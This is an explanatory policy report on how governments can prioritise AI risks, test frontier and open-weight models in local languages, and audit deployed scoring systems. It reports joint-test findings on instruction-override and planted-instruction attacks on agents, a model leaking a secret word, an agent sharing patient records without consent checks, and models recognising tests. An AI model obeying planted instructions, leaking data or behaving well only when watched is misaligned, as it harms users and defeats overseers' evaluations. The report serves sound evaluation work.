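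A government waiting for incidents at home would have had nothing to report about Anthropic's Mythos model, although testers already knew about its hacking risk. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the preview version generally available because of that risk, and Britain's AI safety institute independently judged the model's cyber skills a "step up" from other frontier models, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security.

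According to the same article, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered software flaws, and Mythos could exploit flaws within minutes or hours of discovery. If an agency had 1,000 known flaws, attackers would exploit 50 or 60 of them at the historical rate, so the agency could fix the most likely targets first and the rest later. If a model makes attacks easy to build, the agency can no longer safely wait to fix the rest, and a quarterly incident report would arrive weeks after the break-ins.

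In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to boost cyberattacks dramatically could be months away. This is a good argument for testing frontier models before release, though most governments can use the results of tests done elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years* lists the alliance's advice, which includes faster software patching, tighter access controls and fewer systems exposed to the internet. To act on such advice, a government needs someone who reads the warnings promptly and has the authority to make agencies respond.

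Borrowing has a weakness here, though, because a foreign government may hear that a model can find flaws in its systems without being able to use the model to find them first. The same newspaper reported that Washington had ordered Anthropic that month to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos and another powerful model, Fable 5. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that even siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and suggests that countries outside the leading powers coordinate instead.

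### A method for choosing

A government can compare possible studies by turning each risk into a question it could investigate, then giving the question four scores from 1 to 5:

- **Severity:** how bad the harm would be, including whether anyone could undo it.
- **Local exposure:** how likely the harm is to reach the country in the next three years, and how many people or essential services it could affect.
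- **Borrowed evidence:** how well findings from elsewhere already answer the question for this country.
- **Cost of finding out:** from a few weeks of staff time (1) to a specialised laboratory (5).

The priority score is then:

severity × exposure × (6 − borrowed evidence) ÷ cost

A study scores lower if the government can borrow good evidence from elsewhere, because the study would add less. The scores rank possible studies rather than the risks themselves, so a study of a terrible risk can score low if the government is unlikely to learn anything new from it.

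The table applies the method to a hypothetical country where most adults use mobile money and the welfare ministry is about to let software decide which households qualify for help. Loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, has two rows because it raises two different questions. All the scores are illustrative judgements.

| Question | Severity | Exposure | Borrowed evidence | Cost | Priority |
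|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-aided bank fraud:** how much do customers lose, and to which tricks? | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 22.5 |
| **Welfare scoring:** how many eligible households does the system reject? | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 26.7 |
| **Loss of control, worldwide:** can developers keep control of their most advanced models? | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| **Loss of control, at home:** could the country cut off AI agents and keep payments, power and records running? | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 37.5 |

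Foreign evidence covers many of the tricks used in bank fraud. A Cambridge University report calls cybercrime perhaps the most immediate risk from advanced AI and describes convincing scam emails in multiple languages, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*. But foreign evidence can't show how much the country itself loses to fraud. To learn that, the unit could examine a sample of complaints to banks and mobile money companies and interview some of the victims.

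A government would also have to measure the welfare system's error rate itself, because no foreign study can supply it. During a trial, caseworkers could visit a random sample of 400 households that the software rejected. If 60 turned out to be eligible, the estimated error rate would be 15 percent, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. At that rate, if the software rejected 200,000 households, about 30,000 of those rejections would be wrong.

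People who disagree about runaway AI might still agree on some of the work, as the two rows on loss of control show. If an analyst thinks the danger is close and raises the exposure score to 5, the question about developers' control still scores only 15, the lowest in the table, because a small team without deep access would struggle to add to what foreign laboratories know. The disagreement matters more for the question about the country's own systems, which scores 12.5 if exposure is 1 and 62.5 if it is 5. But a shutdown drill would also prepare the country for ordinary hackers and power cuts, so even a sceptic has some reason to hold one. An AI agent can also reach a government that never bought it, as Australia learned from the Medicare breach.

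One weakness of the method is that small changes in ratings can reorder close results. If the borrowed evidence on bank fraud should be rated 2 instead of 3, fraud scores 30 and overtakes welfare. It is better to treat such close scores as a tie and start with the risk tied to the earliest decision, which here is the launch of the welfare system.

A scale from 1 to 5 also understates catastrophes. Losing control of advanced AI worldwide could be thousands of times worse than a wave of bank fraud, but its severity score in the table is less than twice as high. If its severity were scored as 50, the question about developers would have a priority score of 90 and come first. Studying that question would still waste money if the team couldn't answer it. A sensible safeguard is to assign someone to follow the evidence on every risk with a severity of 5, whatever its priority score.

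International rankings can help fill in the severity column. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) names misuse and crime, information integrity, and critical systems as the most pressing current concerns, and treats catastrophic and existential risks as a separate area with potentially far-reaching effects. But a global ranking can't show how exposed a particular country is, or what its own analysts could find out with few resources.

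In this example, two of the five analysts might work on the welfare trial and one on fraud. A fourth could plan the shutdown drill with the computer security team, and the fifth could read foreign tests and warnings and check the inbox for incident reports. The unit should rescore the questions at least twice a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a major new model, because the Five Eyes agencies warn that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months.

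## How can a government test a frontier model it did not build?

How a government can test a frontier model depends on what access the developer allows. Anyone can question a public chatbot and look for dangerous answers. Far fewer people can try a model before its release, and hardly anyone outside the company can read the developer's records of its own tests. The table lists the main levels of access, from shallowest to deepest.

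| Level of access | What a tester can conclude | Who grants it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public queries | How the service answers on the day of the test, with its safeguards on | The developer or a cloud company, to any customer | The company closes the account, leaves the country or replaces the model |
| Researcher account | How the model behaves in larger tests, sometimes with some safeguards off | The developer, after an application or agreement | The developer ends the agreement or changes its terms |
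| Downloadable weights | How one fixed version behaves under any conditions the tester chooses, and partly why | The developer, to everyone who accepts the licence | Nobody can recall a copy, but the developer can stop publishing new models |
| Pre-release version | What a model can do before the public or attackers have it | The developer, usually to a few testers it trusts | The developer withdraws the version, or its home government forbids access |
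| Internal records | What the developer tested, what it found and what went wrong | The developer by choice, or because a law or court requires it | The developer stops sharing, unless the law obliges it to continue |

If a model gives a dangerous answer through the developer's public service, testers know that it can do so. A harmless answer is harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill, it may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked what it wrote. A researcher account helps testers distinguish between these explanations if the developer agrees to switch off the filters. The developer can also replace the model behind a public service without changing the name, so testers should record the version and date of every answer. Some companies forbid attempts to draw out harmful material, so written permission protects the account and the staff.

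Outside testers can change a release mainly through pre-release access, but they may get only a few days or weeks, and the developer can still alter the model after testing. Some facts can be found only in the developer's internal records. Testing ChatGPT would not have shown Australia that an unreleased agent had broken into its Medicare portal, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

### Who has had more than public access?

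Among governments in the Global South, Kenya probably has the best-documented record of testing. It belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and has graded models' answers in two joint tests. But Singapore ran the models and sent out the results for grading, so Kenya gained experience and a say in the method, but not its own deep access to the models.

In September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications. Such a framework could lead to deeper access, but it does not by itself give a government the right to test unreleased models.

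The most restricted releases of 2026 suggest that deep access to a model can easily be lost. Britain's AI safety institute tested the restricted preview of Claude Mythos, the model that the US government ordered closed to foreign nationals in June. In September, OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios.

None of these restrictions singled out the Global South. The June order restricted access by nationality, so as written it excluded a tester in Paris as well as one in Nairobi, and it is unclear whether any government in the Global South had access before the order. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, had said in February that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety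 Research Network* (2026).

A government can still ask for deep access, and a group of governments that buy together may be more likely to get it. But no testing programme should depend on permission that a company or a foreign state can suddenly withdraw. The testers should keep their own copies of every prompt, answer and setting, so that they still have the evidence if they lose access.

### Testing open-weight models

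A government can test an open-weight model without anyone's continuing permission. Its testers can keep using the exact same version, repeat a test a year later, and change one setting at a time to see its effect. They can also measure what happens inside the model, as researchers did when they compared refusal signals in Hausa and English. Prompts can stay on site, which matters if a test uses real patients' notes.

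The results are direct evidence about a model that anyone, including a criminal, can download. They are weaker evidence about a closed model, which was trained differently and usually has extra filters. If the nurses' chatbot runs on a closed model, the health ministry can practise testing on an open one, but it still has to test the product it is buying.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in ability. A warning about what a closed model can do is therefore also a rough forecast of what will soon be available to everyone. The lag may be longer or shorter for a particular skill, such as hacking, and the estimate compares the models' abilities, not their safety.

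Running the largest open-weight models takes a powerful machine. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory on accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, plus working memory for the conversations in progress. A machine with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, at 141 gigabytes each, has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 128 for working memory. That is enough for short questions, but long documents or many conversations at once could need a second machine.

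Rental prices differ between suppliers and change often. If an accelerator costs $4 an hour, which is an assumption rather than a quotation, the costs for a machine with eight are:

| Use of the machine | Hours | Cost at $4 per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One working week | 40 | $1,280 |
| Two weeks without a break | 336 | $10,752 |
| Thirty days without a break | 720 | $23,040 |

At $2 an hour these costs would halve, and at $8 they would double.

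One working week is more than enough for a test of written questions. Suppose a ministry runs 1,000 prompts five times each, and the answers average 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A machine that produces 500 tokens a second across all conversations would finish in 100 minutes. Installation, trial runs and mistakes will take up most of the week. Tests of agents need far more computing, because an agent may take dozens of steps on a single task.

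Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter and fits on one accelerator. Testers can also compress a trillion-parameter model to half a byte per parameter, so that it needs only about 500 gigabytes. But compression can change a model's answers, so testers should report that their results apply to the compressed version.

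### A safety test in the nurses' language

A health ministry whose clinic nurses speak Hausa could ask hundreds of questions about the model, so it should start with the decision it has to make. France's institute gives the same advice to testers with little time, computing power or access, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by Britain's AI safety institute (UK AISI). The French institute recommends working out which results would change the next step, then running a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

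The ministry has to decide whether to start a pilot. It chooses one harm to test for, the model's failure to send a patient to hospital in an emergency. Before seeing any results, it decides to start the pilot only if the failure rate in Hausa is below 5 percent. Without a limit set in advance, officials who want the chatbot could accept almost any result.

Hausa-speaking nurses then write 500 short cases in the words their colleagues would use. Translating English cases would be quicker but could miss the problem the ministry is looking for. Digital Watch reports an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who has worked in Malawi. The local phrase for "waters have broken", a sign that labour may be starting, translates literally as "thrown away water", so a model could miss the urgency.

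*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes similar problems in a joint test by AI safety institutes. English names left in translated prompts produced a mixture of languages. Canadian testers translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer made sense as tests of misuse.

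The nurses' set also needs mild cases. A model that sends everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would be useless in a clinic when the hospital is a day's journey away. The testers can score unnecessary referrals separately. Bilingual nurses translate the 500 emergency cases into English for comparison, and a second person checks each translation. The ministry keeps the whole set private.

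Next, the testers put each case to the model in a new conversation, so that earlier cases do not affect the answer. If possible, they use the vendor's actual product, since its instructions and filters also shape what the nurse sees. They decide in advance how to treat odd answers. In one part of the joint test, for example, 62 percent of the answers to Japanese prompts came back in English. A correct answer in English may be useless to a nurse who can't read it, so the ministry might count it as a failure.

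Two clinicians who read Hausa then grade every answer without seeing each other's grades, and a third can settle their disagreements. They need a written rule with examples of borderline cases. Telling the nurse to "consider hospital if the patient gets worse" may be sensible for a fever but fatal for a haemorrhage. In the joint test's Korean section, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Korean team recommended grades with several levels rather than a yes or no.

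### Checking the graders

A high rate of agreement between graders can be misleading when most answers are safe. If two graders each call 90 percent of answers safe and choose at random, they will still agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure with a maximum of 1, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

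If the clinicians score poorly, the ministry should rewrite the rule and grade again, because more prompts won't fix a rule that people read differently.

Japan's results in the joint test are a good reason not to rely solely on another AI model to grade answers. On 400 prompts, the AI judge and the human graders agreed 90 percent of the time about whether one model's answers were acceptable. Chance would produce about 74 percent agreement, so kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.62, which many researchers would call substantial. But the humans found 81 unacceptable answers and the judge caught only 41 of them. A government that relied on the judge would have reported a failure rate of 10 percent instead of 20. With the other model, the judge caught 11 of 30 unacceptable answers. It did not reject any answer that the humans accepted from either model. The graders could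 see the judge's verdicts, which may have made the agreement look better.

An AI judge can still save time in a large test if people check a random sample of the answers it passes. Suppose it flags 250 of 5,000 answers as failures and clinicians confirm them all. The clinicians then read a random 400 of the 4,750 answers it passed and find 16 failures, or 4 percent. That suggests about 190 failures among all the answers it passed, which raises the estimated overall failure rate from 5 percent to about 8.8 percent.

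The ministry's test is small enough for people to grade every answer to the emergency cases. If each case takes 15 minutes to write and 10 to translate and check, and two graders each spend three minutes on each of 1,000 answers, the work takes about 308 hours, or about two of the 60 person-months that a unit of five has in a year. The mild cases would take some additional time. The main cost is likely to be people's time rather than computing.

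### How much can 500 answers prove?

Suppose the model fails on 20 of the 500 English cases and 45 of the 500 Hausa cases, which is 4 percent and 9 percent. The difference is 5 percentage points, but another set of 500 cases would give a slightly different result. For two separate samples, the 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 500) = 0.030

The real gap is therefore probably between about 2 and 8 points. The model almost certainly does worse in Hausa, but the ministry can't tell whether the gap is small or large. The Hausa rate is 9 percent, give or take about 2.5 points, which is clearly over the ministry's limit of 5 percent. The English rate could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 5.7 percent, so the model might exceed the limit in English too.

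Because the ministry used the same cases in both languages, it can narrow the range a little by comparing each case with its own translation. If 15 cases failed in both languages, 5 only in English and 30 only in Hausa, the range would shrink to about 2.7 to 7.3 points. This requires no extra testing, as long as the testers record which cases are paired.

A test without any failures also needs careful reporting, because it does not prove that the model is safe. Suppose the ministry runs 300 more cases to see whether the model ever recommends a fatal dose, and it never does. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The ministry can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation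 of this upper limit. At 20,000 consultations a month, a rate just under 1 percent could still mean almost 200 fatal recommendations a month.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers write 30 cases and make 10 slight variations of each, they have 300 prompts. But if the correlation between variations of the same case is 0.5, those prompts give only as much information as about 55 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. Running one prompt 300 times is even worse, because it only measures how often the model fails on that prompt.

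None of these calculations can correct for unrealistic cases. If the nurses wrote tidy, complete descriptions but real users send hurried messages full of abbreviations, the failure rate in clinics may be above the range given by the margin of error. The ministry's public report should state how it chose the cases, who graded the answers, how often the graders agreed, which version of the model it tested, how many answers failed, and the margin of error.

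### What the joint tests found

Few governments seem ready to do all of this testing alone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Joint tests let a government contribute expertise in its language and learn the method without running everything itself.

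The network of institutes held its first two joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI. The first was a pilot on a single model. Members ran it on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

The second test, which Vij and colleagues describe, dealt more directly with language. Singapore led it, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions.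 Singapore ran the models, an AI judge graded the answers, and people in each country checked the grades.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average, and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results, a much smaller gap than some studies of individual languages would suggest. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

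The gap was larger for attempts to override instructions. Korean testers examined 127 cases in which such an attempt worked in only one of the two languages. That language was Korean in 98 cases and English in 29. If the models were equally vulnerable in both languages, chance would rarely put the Korean figure above 75. Some cases may overlap, because they come from two models and one set of prompts, but overlap can't explain such a large imbalance. In the Cantonese test, which covered only privacy and intellectual property, the models were about as likely to do worse in English as in Cantonese. A single "language gap" score for a model would hide this difference between types of harm.

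Kenya's team graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers and found some that mixed English and Kiswahili, misread the prompt, or refused only after giving part of the harmful information. One model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. The AI judge also made simple mistakes, such as not counting an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. In Kiswahili, the two models were up to 31 percentage points apart in some categories.

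The network's third test covered agents, and the results were published on 17 July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part in detail. It had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay left out. Each agent could use simulated tools to send messages, open files or move money. Some tasks were plainly criminal. In others, an ordinary user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, or the request was too vague to carry out safely without asking for more details.

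Kenya did more this time, writing 10 of the fraud tasks (covering phishing and impersonation) and their tools, and grading the Kiswahili results. A larger closed model handled 50.6 percent of the Kiswahili tasks safely, and a smaller open-weight model handled 19.9 percent. In one failure that should worry any health ministry, the larger model shared patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

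The test can't establish that these agents were less safe in Kiswahili than in English. The overall pass rate was 35.3 percent in Kiswahili and about 40 percent in English, but each figure rests on 312 results, and if those results were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points. The test does show a difference between the two models in Kiswahili, where the gap was 31 points with a margin of about 10. A ministry choosing between the models would learn more from that gap than from the comparison of languages.

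Results from the smaller groups of tasks are even less conclusive. The larger model passed all 13 Kiswahili fraud tasks that contained a malicious instruction, but that is consistent with a failure rate as high as 21 percent. The pass rates also reflect both safety and competence, since an agent could fail a harmless task just by using a tool incorrectly. The two AI judges were little help in Kiswahili, disagreeing with Kenya's graders in 38 and 42 percent of cases.

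The exercises did one main run for each model and language, had too few graders for thorough cross-checking, and tested models that are now well behind the frontier. They are more useful as a guide to method than as ratings of today's models. Singapore has put the prompts and scoring from the second test on Moonshot, which is free to use, so a government with no test of its own could start there. But those prompts are public, and newer models may have been trained on them.

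The network has since turned some of these lessons into guidance. UK AISI reports that in July 2026 the network's members completed a first document on good practice for outside testers. It covers choosing a benchmark, keeping results comparable, keeping logs, and making a proper effort to bring out what a model can do.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

Developers could do some of the testing in many languages, and they have promised to. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India announced two voluntary commitments by leading AI companies and Indian developers. The Indian developers included Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

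Under the first commitment, companies are to publish anonymised and combined findings on how people use AI, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* describes a shared platform for the data. These findings might help a labour ministry, especially if companies break them down by country and language. But they are unlikely to show that a chatbot gave a nurse dangerous advice, because combining the data removes the individual conversations.

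The second commitment is to test models in more languages and local settings, which comes closer to what the health ministry needs. Developers can't easily claim that the problem is unknown. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body that leading developers founded, acknowledges that safety training can weaken outside English. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

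*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the testing commitment clear but nonbinding. Participants can choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. One company could run 50 translated exam questions in Hindi, while another could run 5,000 prompts written by native speakers in 20 languages. Both could say they had kept their promise, but a government could not compare their scores.

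Some work to fill this gap began the day after the announcement, when research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Watch reports that the network's plans for its first year included multilingual benchmarks, guidance for public purchasing and an evaluation of health information systems. Abhishek Singh of India's national AI programme hoped the network would help companies comply with the commitments. At the same launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

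In April, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that aims to make results easier to reproduce and compare across countries. Such standards usually take several years to pass review and voting, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The health ministry can move faster through its contract. Before paying, it can require the vendor to state how many prompts it ran in Hausa, who wrote the prompts and graded the answers, which version it tested and how many answers failed, or to disclose that it has no such results.

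### When a model recognises the test

A careful test can still give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models are becoming able to tell tests from real use, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy*.

In the English-language part of the joint test of agents, Seah and colleagues noted at least two cases with one model and five with the other in which the agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. One agent, asked to invent an identity and submit an official application with it, did so but warned that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Unrealistic tools caused much of this awareness, but not all of it. The agent may have gone ahead only because it believed that nobody would be harmed, in which case the test overstated the danger. If an agent instead behaved well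 because it suspected a test, the test would understate the danger, and the testers would be less likely to notice.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its safe answers are evidence only of how it behaves in tests, and running more prompts doesn't solve this problem. Testers can make recognition less likely by using realistic tools, names and message formats. They can also read the reasoning that an agent writes down as it works, although this may not reveal everything that influenced its choice.

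The health ministry could also write a random half of its cases as exam questions and the rest as hurried clinic messages, with the abbreviations and spelling that nurses use. If the model does much better on the exam questions, the ministry won't know whether the model recognised a test or struggled with untidy writing. Either way, the failure rate on the clinic messages is the better guide to how the model will perform for nurses.

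## How can a government check AI systems already in use?

Written test cases can help a health ministry predict how the nurses' chatbot will behave. After a year of use, an audit can examine how it behaved and what happened to patients. Many of the systems that governments use to make decisions about people are statistical formulas rather than frontier models. They give each person a score, such as how likely a child is to need protection, and staff act on the highest scores. A government can audit one of these systems without a foreign laboratory's permission, although it may need the vendor's help.

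*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes several such audits in unusual detail. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, sells audits and carried out most of the ones they discuss, and Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of auditors. They have an interest in concluding that the world needs more audits, but they also report previously unpublished findings.

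### An audit, step by step

The most alarming of these findings come from a child-welfare system in a Latin American country, kept anonymous for confidentiality. The system scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven government sources, including school and criminal records. Eticas audited it in 2019 and 2020.

Auditors begin by establishing what a system is for, who uses its scores and what they do with them. This can take time, because the minister's announcement, the technical manual and the staff may describe the system differently. This system's official purpose was to find children whose rights were at risk and who needed support. Each month the system produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with an alert for every child in the top 5 percent of scores.

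The auditors then check whether the model predicts what the system is meant to predict. No database records whether a child's rights are at risk, so developers have to choose a recorded event as a substitute, or proxy. In this case the proxy was a child's entry into a protection programme that involved separation from the family. Of five candidates, the model could predict this one best, but another was closer to the harm. Many children suffer serious abuse without ever entering such a programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. Those children look safe in the data, so the system directs caseworkers to children who resemble the agency's past cases. Auditors can measure the problem by taking a group of children whom hospitals or schools know to have suffered serious harm and counting how many the system flagged.

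Next, the auditors compare the people the system scores with the people in its training data. The developers had excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing. The system still scored them every month, and nobody knew how accurate those scores were. The government's own records can also have gaps. Many migrant children had no national identification number and were probably missing from some databases. The model rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. The auditors thought it more plausible that the state knew too little about foreign children than that those children were safer. A household survey or a local charity's records can help show which explanation is right, because they can include people missing from the government's databases.

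The auditors also count errors separately for each group, because a system can work badly for one group even when its average results are good. The developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, yet indigenous children still received higher risk scores than other children. Other variables, such as parents' education and the income of the municipality, can carry much of the same information. Leaving out indigenous status mainly made the difference harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status to check the system, but not using it to score children.

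A higher average score for one group is not itself an error, since some groups do face more danger. Scores in this system rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and the researchers concluded that it worked in practice as a poverty detector. But poverty may also make separation more likely, so the scores could have been accurate predictions. Comparing them with later separations would not fully settle whether they were. If officials watched poor families more closely, they would have separated more poor children from their parents, and the model would look accurate partly because it followed the same pattern.

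Finally, the auditors find out what happens after a decision. Flagging a poor family can do some good if a caseworker brings food and a school place, but it could break up the family for being poor if the caseworker comes to remove the child. The auditors can follow a sample of cases to see whether staff overrode the score, how long help took to arrive, whether the family could appeal, and what happened to children the system didn't flag.

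Some faults appear only once a system is in use. The law allowed the city of Buenos Aires to use its facial recognition system only to look for people on a list of fugitives. In 2022, technical examiners working under a court order found that someone had used it to run queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. A test of the software's accuracy would not have revealed this, because the fault lay in how people used it.

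### Why most alerts can be wrong

Developers often describe a system by two rates. Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom it flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it correctly leaves alone. Suppose both are 90 percent, and a ministry screens 10,000 people, of whom 1 percent are affected:

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
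| **Not flagged** | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system flags 1,080 people, but only 90 of them, about 8 percent, are affected. The unaffected group is so large that even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones. In general:

share of alerts that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

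If prevalence, the share of people affected, were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, half of the alerts would be right. A system that did well in a ward full of very sick patients can therefore give mostly false alarms when a ministry extends it to the general population, even if nobody changes the software. At 1 percent prevalence, raising sensitivity to 100 percent would still leave only about 9 percent of alerts right, while raising specificity to 99 percent would make about 48 percent right.

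The child-welfare system shows how a headline figure can hide this problem. Its reported performance was 0.94 on a common measure, the area under the ROC curve. This means that if someone picked one separated child and one other child at random, the model would give the separated child the higher score 94 percent of the time. That is not the same as 94 percent accuracy, and a caseworker can't tell from it how well the alerts work. At the score where the system issued alerts, it caught 73 percent of the children who were in fact separated.

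The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many alerts were right. Separation affected about 3 in every 1,000 children. Among 100,000 children, there would be about 300 separations and 5,000 alerts, and the alerts would cover 219 of the 300. Only about one alert in 23 would be right, though choosing 5,000 children at random would find only about 15 of the 300. The alerts could help a social worker decide which families to visit first with an offer of help, but an alert would be very weak grounds for removing a child.

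### A hospital alarm in Brazil

False alerts matter less when they are easy to check. Robot Laura, a system in Brazilian hospitals, warns staff when a patient seems likely to deteriorate. It uses the last five sets of vital signs from a 24-hour period, and each hospital agrees its own alert thresholds with the developer. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit it and published the report that year.

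The auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff, reviewed the handling of personal data, and analysed 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. The model predicted which patients would die in hospital, and its designers had deliberately made it overcautious. It predicted death for 31.2 percent of men and 26.2 percent of women, but only 17.4 percent of men and 12.3 percent of women died. The rate of missed cases was 5 to 6 percent. Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases is probably sensible, because a nurse can check a false alarm in a few minutes, whereas a patient whose case is missed may die.

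The system did worse for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9 percent of the alerts for men were right, but only 39.3 percent of those for women. The system also missed young women's cases at 1.43 times the comparison group's rate, above the auditors' limit of 1.25. A hospital can't solve both problems by moving the alert threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the young women in danger but cause more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse. To improve both, the developer would have to make the model better at telling which young women are at risk.

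The auditors recommended warning staff that the system underestimates risk for women aged 18 to 39, recalibrating it around the threshold, and testing it again. They also recommended giving staff and patients the error rates for each group.

These results come from a single hospital, and the developer supplied the records. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't say how many young patients the records included. With 30 alerts for each sex, the margin of error on the 29-point gap between young men and women would be about 24 points. With 200 alerts for each, it would be about 9. Alarms that people act on are also hard to audit. If a nurse responds to an alert and saves the patient, the records show a predicted death that didn't happen, so the success looks like a false alarm. Auditors can reduce this problem by checking what staff did after each alert.

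### How rarely anyone looks

Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or about ten to fifteen on a stricter definition. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 known algorithms, and the researchers who listed them often couldn't find out whether an agency still used them.

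It would be wrong to divide one number by the other, because the 234 cover only one region's public sector, while the audits cover several regions and include tests of commercial products, such as three studies of face and speech recognition in India. The count also leaves out unpublished audits, and the search may have missed some published ones. But a more thorough search would have to find many more audits to change the overall result. The search found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

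Some of the missing audits were done but never published. Eticas delivered its report on the child-welfare system in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The authors don't know whether anyone acted on the recommendations, and they assume the system is still scoring children. Eticas also audited a national system for matching job seekers to vacancies, and that report is also unpublished. Officials have little reason to release an embarrassing report unless they promised to before they knew the findings.

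According to the paper, four faults recur in the systems that Eticas has evaluated:

- Developers choose a target because it is easy to predict, even if it is a poor measure of the harm.
- Claims about performance collapse once someone accounts for how rare the problem is.
- Systems score kinds of people who were absent from the training data.
- Bias remains after developers remove characteristics such as ethnicity from the data.

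The child-welfare system had all four faults. The paper reports too little about most of the other systems to establish how common each fault is, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as statistics.

The paper also argues that AI safety institutes neglect systems already in use, but part of its evidence is wrong. It presents the *International AI Safety Report* as the first report of the international network of institutes. The report is a separate review by independent experts, and the paper's bibliography lists it as a British government publication. Its focus on frontier models therefore isn't evidence of what the institutes choose to work on. The network's joint tests are better evidence, because none of them examined a system that a welfare office or hospital was already using.

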